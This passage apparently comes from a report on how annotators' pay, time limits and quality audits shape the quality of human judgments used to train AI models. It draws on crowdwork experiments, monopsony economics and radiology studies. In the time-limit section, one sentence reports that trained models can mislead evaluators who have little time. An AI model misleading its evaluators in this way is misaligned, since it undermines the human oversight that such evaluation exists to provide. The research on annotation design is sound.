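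That value can be much larger than $25. A graduate student who earns $60 an hour annotating, and could otherwise earn $23 as a teaching assistant, would lose nearly $3,000 if removed from a ten-hour-a-week project with eight weeks left. An hourly wage may therefore lead annotators to take more care than the one-batch models predict.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) models a worker on a fixed wage whose supervisor sustains effort by making future employment depend on past evaluations. In the model, the supervisor can commit to that policy, but an annotation vendor often cannot, because the developer may end the project at short notice. An annotator who expects the project to end soon has little to lose by skimming, and the incentive to be careful is weakest in the last days.

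The developer, the vendor and the reviewer also have different interests, which a model with one principal cannot represent. A vendor facing a deadline may prefer a reviewer who approves work quickly, and the reviewer's care is as hard to observe as the annotator's.

Removal also makes errors in the checks more harmful. If a vendor ran the earlier test of 20 golden questions every week, with a pass mark of 18, and removed anyone who failed, a fully careful annotator would have a 54% chance of losing the job within ten weeks. With a pass mark of 16, the chance would be about 2.5%, but annotators could then keep their jobs with somewhat less care.

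## Experiments on piece rates, bonuses and higher pay

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can pay people a few cents or dollars to do a small task. If the buyer rejects the finished work, the worker earns nothing and their approval rating, which many buyers use as a filter, goes down. The tasks take minutes and require no professional training, so they are very different from physicians grading medical answers. But researchers can assign pay at random and plant a known number of errors, which is much harder on a commercial project with experts.

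### Paying by the minute, by the task or by the mark

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, is one of the most direct comparisons of piece rates with pay for time. Workers searched for planets in charts of a star's brightness, drawing boxes around the slight dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. The researchers had added simulated dips to some charts so they could measure precision (the share of a worker's boxes that correctly marked a dip) and recall (the share of dips that the worker marked). They paid one group by the minute, another by the chart and another by the box, at rates meant to give everyone about $5 an hour. Pay did not depend on accuracy.

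| Form of pay | Earned per hour | Seconds per chart | Boxes per chart | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents a minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 3.3 cents a chart | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 2 cents a box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers on the hourly wage spent over 60% longer on each chart than those on the piece rate and scored higher on both measures. As the theory predicts, they also idled for more of their time, 15% compared with 10%. A chart cost about 4.6 cents under the hourly wage and 3.3 cents under the piece rate, so a buyer could have had 140 piece-rate readings for the price of 100 hourly ones. Extra readings help if different people miss different dips, but piece-rate workers had by far the lowest recall on the hardest charts, and a second hurried reader would probably miss many of the same dips.

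Workers paid by the box drew about 40% more boxes than the others, and more of those boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that these workers may come to see more dips without being overtly dishonest. An annotator paid for each mistake found in a model's answer, or for each criterion in a rubric, would have the same incentive to include doubtful ones.

Still, the piece rate lowered precision by only about five points and recall by about four. Workers spent four times as long on each chart as the five-second minimum the site allowed. Many who stopped early told the researchers that they were unsure of their work and afraid it would be rejected.

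Piece rates can also work well where bad work is easy to see. Mao and colleagues cite a study of Safelite, a windshield replacement company that became 44% more productive after switching from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite had a policy that discouraged careless installation. A badly fitted windshield tends to leak, and the company can find out who fitted it, whereas a developer can seldom trace a weakness in a model to one annotator.

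### Bonuses and guaranteed pay

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) studied the fear of rejection directly. They gave 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes and paid each worker $0.50 to find and correct them. After workers accepted the task, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of six treatments, which combined three bonus rules with two base-pay rules.

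Some workers heard nothing about a bonus, some got a $1 bonus regardless of quality, and some got $1 only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Half of each group was guaranteed the base pay if they found at least one typo, and every article had a typo in its first few lines. The other half got no guarantee, as is usual on Mechanical Turk.

The table shows how many more or fewer typos each group found, on average, than workers with no bonus and no guarantee.

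| Bonus | Base pay not guaranteed | Base pay guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (comparison group) | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | About 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | No significant change from +1.3 |

Workers found more typos when Ho and colleagues offered a bonus for quality, and also when everyone received a bonus. The quality bonus cost much less because just under half the workers earned it. Ho and colleagues paid an average of $0.97 per worker under the quality bonus and $1.50 under the bonus for everyone. Each additional typo found cost about 36 cents under the quality bonus and 77 cents under the bonus for everyone.

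These effects are modest for an article with 20 typos. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the large sample suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the expected direction, and the effects of both bonuses were barely statistically significant (p = 0.042 and p = 0.036 after correction for multiple comparisons). But a follow-up experiment with new workers found nearly the same effect for the quality bonus (1.2 typos).

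Guaranteeing payment had the largest effect, which was to make the work worse. Workers with no guarantee apparently believed that a buyer might reject a poor submission, so even a fixed payment gave them a reason to be careful. Ho and colleagues call this an implicit performance-based payment. The guarantee made no significant difference to workers with a quality bonus, probably because they already had a clear target and assumed that anyone who reached it would be paid.

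### How large the bonus is and how hard it is to earn

In the follow-up experiments, Ho and colleagues kept the $0.50 base pay and varied the bonus from $0 to $1. A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect. Across the full range, workers found 1.4 more typos per additional dollar of bonus, with diminishing returns toward the top.

Five cents probably did so little because it paid poorly for the extra time. Each additional minute spent on the article was associated with finding 0.42 more typos, so finding 1.3 more would take about three minutes if the relationship were causal. Five cents for three minutes is $1 an hour, and these workers could earn about $6 an hour from the base pay alone.

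The pass mark for earning the bonus mattered less than the size of the bonus. Requiring workers to find 25% of the typos that others had found worked about as well as requiring 75%, although the 25% result was statistically weaker. When workers had to find all of them, their results did not differ significantly from those of workers with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

Another group could earn the bonus by finding five typos. The article contained 20, so this was practically the same as the 25% target, but workers didn't know the total. Workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more typos than those told to find five. About 0.8 of that gap came from the five-typo group doing worse than workers offered no bonus. This fits the prediction from contract theory that people reduce their effort toward a low pass mark when they know it. A vendor that tells annotators exactly how many checks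 they must pass may get less careful work than one that compares them with their colleagues.

Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison on another task, in which workers decided whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They first recruited a panel of workers and then randomly assigned each one a pay offer, so that a better offer could not attract better workers. Workers offered $1.50 did better than those offered $0.50, and workers offered $0.50 plus a $1 bonus for 80% accuracy did better than both groups.

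This contradicts the prediction that an unconditional raise does not make a given person more careful. Whether workers knew about the extra dollar beforehand or were surprised by it made no significant difference, which suggests that they were not repaying an unexpected kindness. An earlier experiment on the freelance site oDesk did find an effect of surprise when an employer hired people at $3 an hour and then raised their pay to $4. Those jobs lasted about three hours, while the Mechanical Turk tasks lasted about nine minutes. Expert annotation is more like the longer jobs, so a surprise raise could still matter there.

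### The belief that poor work will be rejected

To account for these results, Ho and colleagues add the worker's beliefs to the principal-agent model. A worker who is offered a base payment p and a bonus b chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here Pr(base | q) is the worker's estimate of the chance that the buyer will accept work of quality q, Pr(bonus | q) is the worker's estimate of the chance that such work will earn the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. Workers act on these estimates even if the buyer in fact accepts everything.

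Suppose a worker believes that a buyer accepts 70% of hasty work and 95% of careful work, and pays a quality bonus on 20% of hasty work and 70% of careful work. The worker would need 20 cents to make up for the extra effort of careful work.

| Payment | Expected gain from care | Worth the 20 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, guaranteed | $0 | No |
| $0.50 | $0.125 | No |
| $0.50 plus a $0.05 quality bonus | $0.15 | No |
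| $1.50 with no conditions | $0.375 | Yes |
| $0.50 plus a $1 quality bonus | $0.625 | Yes |

Higher pay makes some workers more careful because they lose more if their work is rejected. Other workers find it easier to be careful, so 12.5 cents is enough of an incentive for them, but guaranteed payment removes that incentive.

The reported differences imply that an extra dollar led even workers who already had a guarantee to find about 1.5 more typos on average, which would not be expected if higher pay helped only because workers feared rejection. Ho and colleagues did not test that comparison, so chance could explain the difference. Perhaps some workers did not believe the guarantee, or people work better for a buyer who pays well.

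### Experiments in which money did not improve quality

In a 2009 study of the same kind of work, Mason and Watts found that higher pay increased how much people did but not how well they did it. In one experiment, described in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, people put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. The images were two seconds apart, which made them hard to sort when traffic was slow. People on higher rates sorted more sets of images, but no more accurately. The magazine calls the payment a bonus for accuracy, but Mao and colleagues describe a fixed payment for each completed task, so the result is better evidence about piece rates than about quality bonuses.

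A survey after the task offers one explanation. Workers said a fair payment would be somewhat more than they had received, and those on higher rates named higher figures. They seem to have used the offered rate as an anchor for judging what the work was worth, so those on higher rates felt no better paid than the others.

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, under which a worker is paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks. For example, a buyer might pay 5 cents for each puzzle or 25 cents for every five. The quota produced better work for less money. A data vendor could likewise pay for comparisons by the batch, but an annotator who ran out of time near the end of a batch would be paid nothing for the comparisons they had finished.

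Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested fourteen financial and social incentives on a content analysis task, in which workers answer questions about material they have examined. Only two of the incentives made much difference. Both tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers, and one took money away from workers who disagreed with the others. If a researcher tests about a dozen useless schemes at the usual 5% significance level, the odds are about even that at least one will appear to work. Because both successful schemes used other workers' answers, chance is a somewhat less likely explanation for their success.

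Ho and colleagues point out that the quality bonuses in that experiment were only $0.03 on a base payment of $0.30. Their own $0.05 bonus, also a tenth of the base pay, had almost no effect either.

Small bonuses may even worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from an IQ test. Students scored better when the payment per correct answer was large enough, but those paid very little scored worse than those paid nothing. One common explanation is that a token payment makes people see the task as badly paid work rather than something to take pride in, though psychologists dispute this.

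In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) offered quality bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on a base of 1 cent and found that the size of the bonus made no difference. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have brought out most of the effort workers could give, leaving little for a larger one to add. The experiment shows that increasing an already generous bonus does not help much, but it cannot show whether bonuses work, because no group worked without one.

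Mason and Watts's result is harder to explain in this way. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies of higher pay either had easy tasks, which they did well even for little money, or were told how much work a buyer expected. Workers in the proofreading experiment had to guess, so a higher payment gave them more reason to make sure their work would be accepted. This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so by giving some workers a clear standard for acceptance. If it is correct, higher pay improves quality mainly where the standard is unclear.

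In an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun, workers looked for five differences between two pictures and then did the same with another pair. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 after the first pair, their results on the second pair declined by 0.62 differences relative to those of workers offered 4 cents both times. The analysis left out workers who could not say afterward whether the bonus had changed, so the effect across all workers was probably smaller. A vendor that opens a project at a high rate to recruit quickly, and then cuts the rate, may get worse work than if it had offered the lower rate from the start.

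### Which tasks respond to effort

Even a large bonus cannot improve the work if trying harder does not help. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. They compared four tasks, using time as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Result without a bonus | More time, better work? | Effect of a $1 quality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Not reported as a percentage | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | About 1.3 more typos |
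| Comparing images | Not reported as a percentage | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | Clear improvement |
| Reading handwriting | 95.2% of words correct | No significant relationship | No significant change |
| Transcribing accented speech | 75.4% of words correct | No significant relationship | No significant change |

Workers already got 95% of the words right in the handwriting task, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two samples, the bonus raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%, just short of statistical significance. The speech result is more informative because workers got a quarter of the words wrong. Ho and colleagues tried three pass marks for the $1 bonus (80%, 85% and 90%), and none helped workers make out more of the heavily accented speech. Across the 97 words, workers with the 85% pass mark did better on 52 and workers without a bonus did better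 on 44, a difference that looks like chance.

Ho and colleagues recommend that a buyer test whether a task is effort-responsive before offering a bonus. The buyer gives the task to a small group at a fixed rate, plots each person's time against the quality of their work, and considers a bonus only if the slower workers did clearly better.

This cheap test could mislead a buyer of expert work. Suppose a cardiologist answers a heart question correctly in four minutes, while a general practitioner takes twelve and gets it wrong. In their combined results, more time goes with worse work, even if each of them would have done better with a few more minutes. To learn whether extra time helps, the buyer would have to compare people of similar knowledge or vary the time the same person spends.

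### How little labor supply responds to pay

A buyer who underpays on Mechanical Turk loses few workers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates the labor supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in the labor a buyer attracts after raising pay by 1%. A large collection of posted tasks and data from five experiments that assigned pay at random both gave an elasticity of about 0.1. At that elasticity, a buyer who halves pay loses only about 7% of the labor.

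Economists call this kind of market power monopsony. If v is the value of the work to the buyer and ε is the elasticity, the most profitable payment is

w = v · ε / (1 + ε)

With an elasticity of 0.1, this is about 9 cents for each dollar of value. Some buyers may pay more because they want careful work or think it fair. But a buyer who cuts pay will see almost no drop in the number of people who accept the task. If workers also take less care when they have less to lose, as in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, the quality of the data will fall, and the buyer may not be able to tell.

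Experts probably respond more strongly to pay, because a lawyer can go back to clients while many Mechanical Turk workers choose among similar tasks at similar rates. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) finds that workers in online markets for short-term remote jobs keep a substantial share of the gains, even though job seekers far outnumber jobs. It attributes this partly to differences among workers, which reduce direct competition. A physicist who knows a particular class of materials is much harder to replace than someone who can label photographs.

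*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) lists three sources of employers' power over pay: the difficulty of finding another job, differences in what workers want from a job, and a small number of employers. Expert annotation has at least two of these, since a few developers buy most of the work and annotators who change vendors have to qualify again. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Putting that share directly into the standard monopsony formula would imply a labor supply elasticity of 2. But part of the remaining third covers recruiting and other costs, and Caldwell and colleagues warn that elasticities are difficult to infer from gaps between pay and the value of work.

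### What carries over to expert annotators

Piece rates should also lead specialists to sacrifice quality for speed, because working faster raises hourly earnings at any pay level. A specialist who saves half an hour gains far more in dollars than a Mechanical Turk worker does, so the temptation to rush is greater. Professional pride may limit the loss of quality, but it would have to outweigh that temptation.

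Bonuses should also work for experts where effort helps, but they would have to be much larger. Suppose a lawyer on a piece rate, whose time is worth $400 an hour, needs 15 minutes to look up the cases cited in a model's answer. If spending that $100 of time raises the lawyer's chance of earning a bonus from 60% to 90%, the bonus has to exceed $333 to make the work worthwhile. A more reliable check would reduce the bonus needed. Paying for the extra 15 minutes may be cheaper still, provided the lawyer spends them on the cases.

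Fear of rejection probably affects experts too, since a vendor can refuse to pay them or remove them from a project, but it may fade with experience. Workers in the proofreading experiment did the task once and had to guess what the buyer would accept. An annotator who has submitted two hundred comparisons knows roughly which mistakes reviewers catch and learns to avoid them. The risk of rejection then gives the annotator no more reason to avoid other mistakes than guaranteed payment would.

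Penalties for disagreeing with other annotators look risky for expert work, though they can discourage guessing on questions that most careful people answer alike. Suppose a model's answer contains a subtle dosing error that only three in ten physicians would catch. Those three would lose money for correctly reporting it, so a physician who expects the penalty has a reason to give the majority's answer.

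The evidence on unconditional payments to professionals is closer to Mason and Watts's findings than to those of Ho and colleagues. The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering prospective peer reviewers $250 and offering them nothing. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) reports that the payment modestly increased the share of invited reviewers who completed a review. Editors assessed 205 of the 333 reviews and found no difference in quality. Reviewing a manuscript is fairly similar to grading a long model answer. But the journal paid for each completed review regardless of its quality, so the trial does not show how reviewers would respond to a quality bonus.

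Literat got a similar result in an experiment on creative work that collected 4,200 written and visual submissions through Mechanical Turk. Higher pay and bonuses led more people to take part, while other strategies made the submissions more creative.

### Judging an essay or a diagnosis

People find more typos when they put in more effort, because a careful reader recognizes a typo on seeing it and another pass through the text turns up a few more. Effort is less reliable for choosing the better of two essays. A second reading may reveal a contradiction, but it will not necessarily settle whether a bold argument is better than a cautious one. Two editors who each spend an hour on the choice may still disagree because they value different things.

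A diagnosis depends more on the physician's knowledge and the information in the case, so it resembles the speech transcription task, where people did no better for a bonus. In an experiment on radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that contextual information about the patient improved performance, while predictions from an AI system did not on average. A developer that wants better medical judgments might therefore gain more by giving annotators a fuller case history than by paying them a bonus.

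Much expert annotation includes work that resembles proofreading. A physician can look up a dose, a programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists. Bonuses and paid time are most likely to help with these checks. A preference comparison mixes them with taste and expertise in a single choice, so a vendor that wants to reward effort may do better to ask for the checks separately. For example, the annotator could list every false statement before choosing an answer.

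Higher pay may also improve work on some tasks more than experiments show, because the quality of the answers is hard to measure. In the earlier example of a pass/fail bonus, raising care from half to full increases the share of answers that match the reference from 72.5% to 95%, and an experimenter needs only about 40 judgments per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If careful annotators match the reference only 60% of the time, as they might on a contested essay, the same increase in care raises the rate from 55% to 60%, and the experimenter needs about 1,500 judgments per group. A small pilot would probably miss the increase in care in the second case.

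Researchers can run experiments of the necessary size with professionals. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, the registered plan for a teleradiology experiment, called for 200 radiologists to read 60 cases each, or 12,000 readings. It randomly assigned payment for accuracy to half of the readings and varied AI assistance and clinical history independently. A vendor could use the same design on preference comparisons, with one group of medical questions that have settled answers and another of contested questions, to test whether the payment improves judgments in each group.

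## Experiments on time limits

A bonus for careful work does little for annotators who don't have time to be careful. Researchers have tested how having less time changes people's judgments, mostly with crowd workers who label images or short texts. In these experiments, some tight limits barely lowered the quality of the work, and one seemed to improve it. People who had to read long documents or medical scans in a hurry did much worse.

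### A time limit that seemed to improve judgments

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers in the US and India to grade how relevant news articles were to a search topic, on a four-level scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare the workers' majority answers with grades that graduate students of information studies had given the same articles. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

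With no time limit, the median worker spent 13 seconds on an article. American workers scored 0.50 and Indian workers 0.47. In a later experiment, the researchers allowed 150 seconds of labor for each article and tested ten ways of dividing it. The table shows six of them.

| Seconds per worker | Workers per article | Kappa, US | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
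| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Maddalena and colleagues conclude that a time limit of 25 to 30 seconds is best. The exact peak is uncertain because American workers also scored 0.60 at 21.5 seconds.

Workers in this experiment could not answer until the time was up. Without a limit, more than three quarters of the American judgments had taken less than 30 seconds, so for most workers the "limit" was a minimum. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, also reports an experiment in which workers could answer early. Americans in that experiment scored 0.47 with a 30-second maximum and 0.49 with a 15-second maximum, about the same as with no limit. Against a second set of reference grades, the 15-second maximum did slightly better than no limit (0.38 to 0.34). Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making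 hasty workers keep looking. The time caps that annotators report at some vendors are maximums, so this result does not support them.

Very short limits lowered quality, with American workers scoring 0.39 when an article disappeared after 3 seconds, compared with 0.52 at 15 seconds. Quality was also lowest on two technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better, although laypeople might find the technical ones hard however much time they had.

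### Letting workers make mistakes and correcting them

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) had workers label images too fast to avoid mistakes. Workers watched ten images per second and pressed the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The researchers told them to expect to miss some.

By the time a worker presses the key, several more images have gone by, so the software has to infer which one the worker meant. In a calibration test, workers pressed the key an average of 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, with a standard deviation of 92. Krishna and colleagues treat this delay as a normal distribution. If a worker presses at time t, an image that appeared at time s gets a weight proportional to

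e^(−(t − s − 378)² / (2 · 92²))

If a worker's press comes 400 milliseconds after an image appears, and every image was equally likely to be the dog, that image has a 42% chance of being the one the worker meant. The next image has a 30% chance, and the previous one has an 18% chance. A single press is weak evidence, but each worker sees the images in a different random order. When five workers react to the same dog, they all add weight to that image, while the rest of their weight falls on whichever images appeared near it in each worker's order.

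In the table, the first figure in each pair is for three workers working at their own pace. The second is for the rapid display, with five workers per item, except for the articles, which had two.

| Workers look for | Seconds per item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 → 0.1 | 99% → 99% | 99% → 94% |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 → 0.1 | 93% → 90% | 89% → 74% |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 → 0.25 | 93% → 94% | 97% → 84% |
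| Synonyms of a word | 6.23 → 0.6 | 89% → 88% | 94% → 86% |
| Articles on a topic | 14.33 → 2 | 96% → 95% | 94% → 81% |

The rapid display barely changed precision but lowered recall. Krishna and colleagues estimate that sorting 20,000 images into 200 classes would cost $11,333 if workers answered a question about every class at their own pace, $1,888 with better-chosen questions, and $228 with both better-chosen questions and the rapid display.

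The lower recall is acceptable when collecting pictures of dogs, because more pictures are easy to find, but not when grading medical answers, because a hurried reader may miss a wrong dose. Krishna and colleagues ran a test closer to this problem, in which workers pressed the key when an image did not contain a dog. Recall fell to 31%, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per image to bring it back to 90%. A dog often stands out at a glance, but a viewer has to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one, just as a grader has to search a whole answer to confirm that it contains no errors.

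The correction does little to catch an error that most hurried readers miss, as was true of extra readings in the planet-search experiment. If each hurried physician has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority vote among five would catch it about 16% of the time, and adding more hurried physicians would lower that rate.

Requiring agreement can also hide the hard cases. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, had 30 people identify dog breeds in images shown for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96%, counting two similar terriers as one breed. (The slight decline at 2.5 seconds may reflect boredom or chance, since each group had only ten people.) When the researchers combined three people's labels and kept only images with enough agreement, the labels were over 99% accurate at every speed. But they kept only 161 of the 250 images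 at 0.1 seconds, compared with 212 at 1 second. The short limit reduced accuracy most for dogs that looked small in the picture, from 95% at 1 second to 69% at 0.1 seconds. A developer who received only the agreed labels would see nearly perfect quality and might not notice which images were missing.

### Reading long documents in a hurry

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a multiple-choice test on passages of up to 6,000 words. Some crowd workers could see the passage for only 40 seconds per question, long enough to skim or search for a keyword, while others read all of it. On half of the questions, most of the hurried workers chose the wrong answer. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority answer of the unhurried readers was right 93.5% of the time. The gap between the two groups is wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers earned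 a bonus for stumping the hurried workers.

Including bonuses, an unhurried answer cost $0.73, only about twice as much as a hurried one at $0.33. Workers spent nearly an hour on each passage but answered 20 questions about it, or under three minutes per question. A vendor could save time in the same way by having one expert grade many answers about the same contract or patient file.

A slightly longer limit may not help if it is still far too short. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022) gave people 90 seconds with similar passages and paid them $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 for a correct answer. In pilot rounds, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A 5,000-word passage takes about 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so even people with two minutes had to skim. A vendor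 that tested only one- and two-minute limits might wrongly conclude that time makes no difference. Later experiments with passages like these showed that trained models can mislead evaluators who have limited time.

Annotators stop reading early even without a time limit. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of model answers on a screen that blurred all the text except the words under the mouse. They earned a fixed $3 for ten comparisons. They skipped more words toward the end of each answer, and more in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). Skipping saves time when an answer is plainly bad from the start, but an annotator can easily miss an error or an important warning in the last paragraph.

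### Experts under time pressure

Radiologists provide some of the most direct evidence on experts. In a pilot experiment, five hospital radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 scans of similar difficulty twice as fast. They missed something major in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

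Records of ordinary work show much weaker effects. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers nearly 4,900 colon scans and finds that radiologists who spent 16% longer on normal scans had a polyp detection rate only about 1% higher. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans they reported with errors and 25.0 minutes on those they reported without errors, though only 27 scans were in the first group.

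These records don't contradict the experiment. Radiologists presumably spend longer on difficult scans, which they are also more likely to misread, and the most skilled may be faster, like the cardiologist in the earlier example. Annotation times are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a large set of image labels collected without a time limit, Lim and colleagues found that about 95% of participants took longer on the images they got wrong. De Langis's annotators read a little more slowly when they disagreed with each other. In video labeling, *Much Ado About Time* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.23 between a worker's time and recall, and almost none between time and precision.

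The slow items were the hard ones, so a vendor that looks only at its time logs could mistake slow work for bad work and shorten the limit.

### Hard limits, piece rates and target times

Vendors can hurry annotators with a hard time limit on each task, a piece rate, or an hourly wage with a target time. All three can produce the same average time per task, but they encourage different mistakes. Suppose a physician needs six minutes to read two model answers and another six to look up a drug interaction, but the vendor has budgeted eight minutes at $60 an hour.

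A hard limit closes the task after eight minutes, before even a conscientious physician can finish looking up the interaction. The physician has to judge from a quick reading, which probably favors answers that are long, well organized and confident. The limit harms judgments of difficult items most, because physicians cannot carry over time saved on easy ones.

At a piece rate of $8, the physician can take twelve minutes, but earns $40 an hour by checking the interaction and $80 an hour by skipping it. Unlike a hard limit, a piece rate gives the physician a reason to skip steps even when there is plenty of time. If annotators can decline tasks, they also have a reason to leave the hard ones to others. People can work much faster when speed is rewarded. In *Beyond monetary incentives* (2019), workers in contests that rewarded speed took about 4.7 seconds to label a name in a tweet, while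 workers on ordinary pay took 9.7 seconds.

Experiments often combine a hard time limit with a piece rate. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which had a 90-second limit, the median worker answered in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the version of the task. These workers may have hurried more because they were paid a fixed amount per question than because of the time limit.

If the physician is paid by the hour and has a target of eight minutes per task, looking up the interaction doesn't reduce their pay but puts them four minutes behind. They can catch up by skipping the checks on the next two tasks and finishing each in six minutes. An annotator who is far behind also has a reason to give whatever judgment needs the least justification.

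US patent examiners work under a similar system. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tracked individual examiners and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them after promotions that reduced the time allowed for each one. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for rejection is expected to grant it. Promotion also brings seniority and usually more experience, so the shorter time may not explain the whole change. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, which suggests that even an allowance that sounds generous can be too short. An annotator who marks an answer correct after finding no errors is in much the same position.

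### Which judgments can be quick

Short time limits do little harm when people can recognize the answer at a glance. An annotator can probably tell within seconds that a model answered in the wrong language, refused a harmless request or was rude to the user. Experts can recognize a lot this quickly. Radiologists notice obvious cancers on chest X-rays that they see for only a quarter of a second, though they sometimes miss subtle ones even with unlimited time.

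Checks such as running code or finding a cited case take longer because thinking faster doesn't speed them up. If a model's answer makes ten factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, an annotator with five minutes can check two. If one of the ten is wrong, the annotator has a 20% chance of finding it, rising to 50% with ten minutes and 100% with twenty. In the experiment on dog breeds, by contrast, viewers gained nothing from looking longer than one second.

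Vendors can still avoid having every annotator repeat the slow work. Parrish and colleagues found that hurried readers did better when they also saw short excerpts chosen by someone who had read the whole passage. Written arguments for each answer gave no further benefit. Similarly, one expert could check the facts in two model answers without a time limit, and several others could use the results to compare the answers quickly. But any mistake by the first expert would affect all the others' judgments.

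## Experiments on quality audits

A vendor that gives annotators enough time still has to find out whether they used it. Many comparisons have no agreed answer to check against, and an annotator who disagrees with a colleague may be careless, mistaken or the only one of the two to notice an error. Vendors therefore audit a judgment by comparing it with another judgment, and they have four main ways to do so.

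| Audit | What it measures | What it rewards | Careless work it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Agreement with a senior person who judges the same item | Care, and judging as the reviewer would | Errors that the reviewer also overlooks |
| Golden questions | Agreement with a stored answer | Care on anything that might be a check | Skimming the hard items, which seldom have a stored answer |
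| Agreement with other annotators | Agreement with colleagues on the same item | Care, and giving the answer others will give | Shortcuts that everyone takes |
| Asking the annotator again | Whether the annotator repeats an earlier choice | Stable judgments, whether from care, memory or a fixed habit | Always choosing the longer answer |

### Expert review and repeated questions

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out when asking the annotator again needs fewer checks than expert review. In their formula for the match rate, (1 + kθ)/2, a larger k makes each check more informative. For expert review, k is the average over all items of

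(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. For repeated questions,

k = 1 − 2s

where s is the share of repeated items on which a careful annotator changes their answer. Repeated questions need fewer checks whenever 1 − 2s is larger than the average of (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Suppose a vendor wants to distinguish fully careful annotators from those who guess on 20% of items. It aims to catch 80% of the guessers while wrongly flagging only 5% of the careful annotators. Careful annotators and the expert each pick A 70% of the time on contested items and 99% of the time on clear ones. Careful annotators change 5% of their answers when they see items again.

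| Check | Match rate with full care | Match rate with 80% care | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, contested items | 58% | 56.4% | About 5,900 |
| Expert review, clear items | 98% | 88% | About 35 |
| Repeated questions | 95% | 86% | About 60 |

Expert review works well on clear items but poorly on contested ones, because two careful people often disagree on those. Liu and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 500 checks per annotator is a best case because it assumes the checker knows exactly how careful people would split on every item. A vendor that counts agreements with one expert would need more checks.

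The advantage of repeated questions depends on why careful people split 70 to 30. If seven in ten firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, each will repeat their own answer, and the 5% figure is reasonable. If instead each person wavers and would pick A seven times out of ten, a careful annotator would change 42% of their answers, k would fall to 0.16, and repeated questions would be no more informative than the expert. Liu and colleagues assume a range of values for s, but a vendor could measure it cheaply by paying a few trusted experts to judge the same items twice, some weeks apart.

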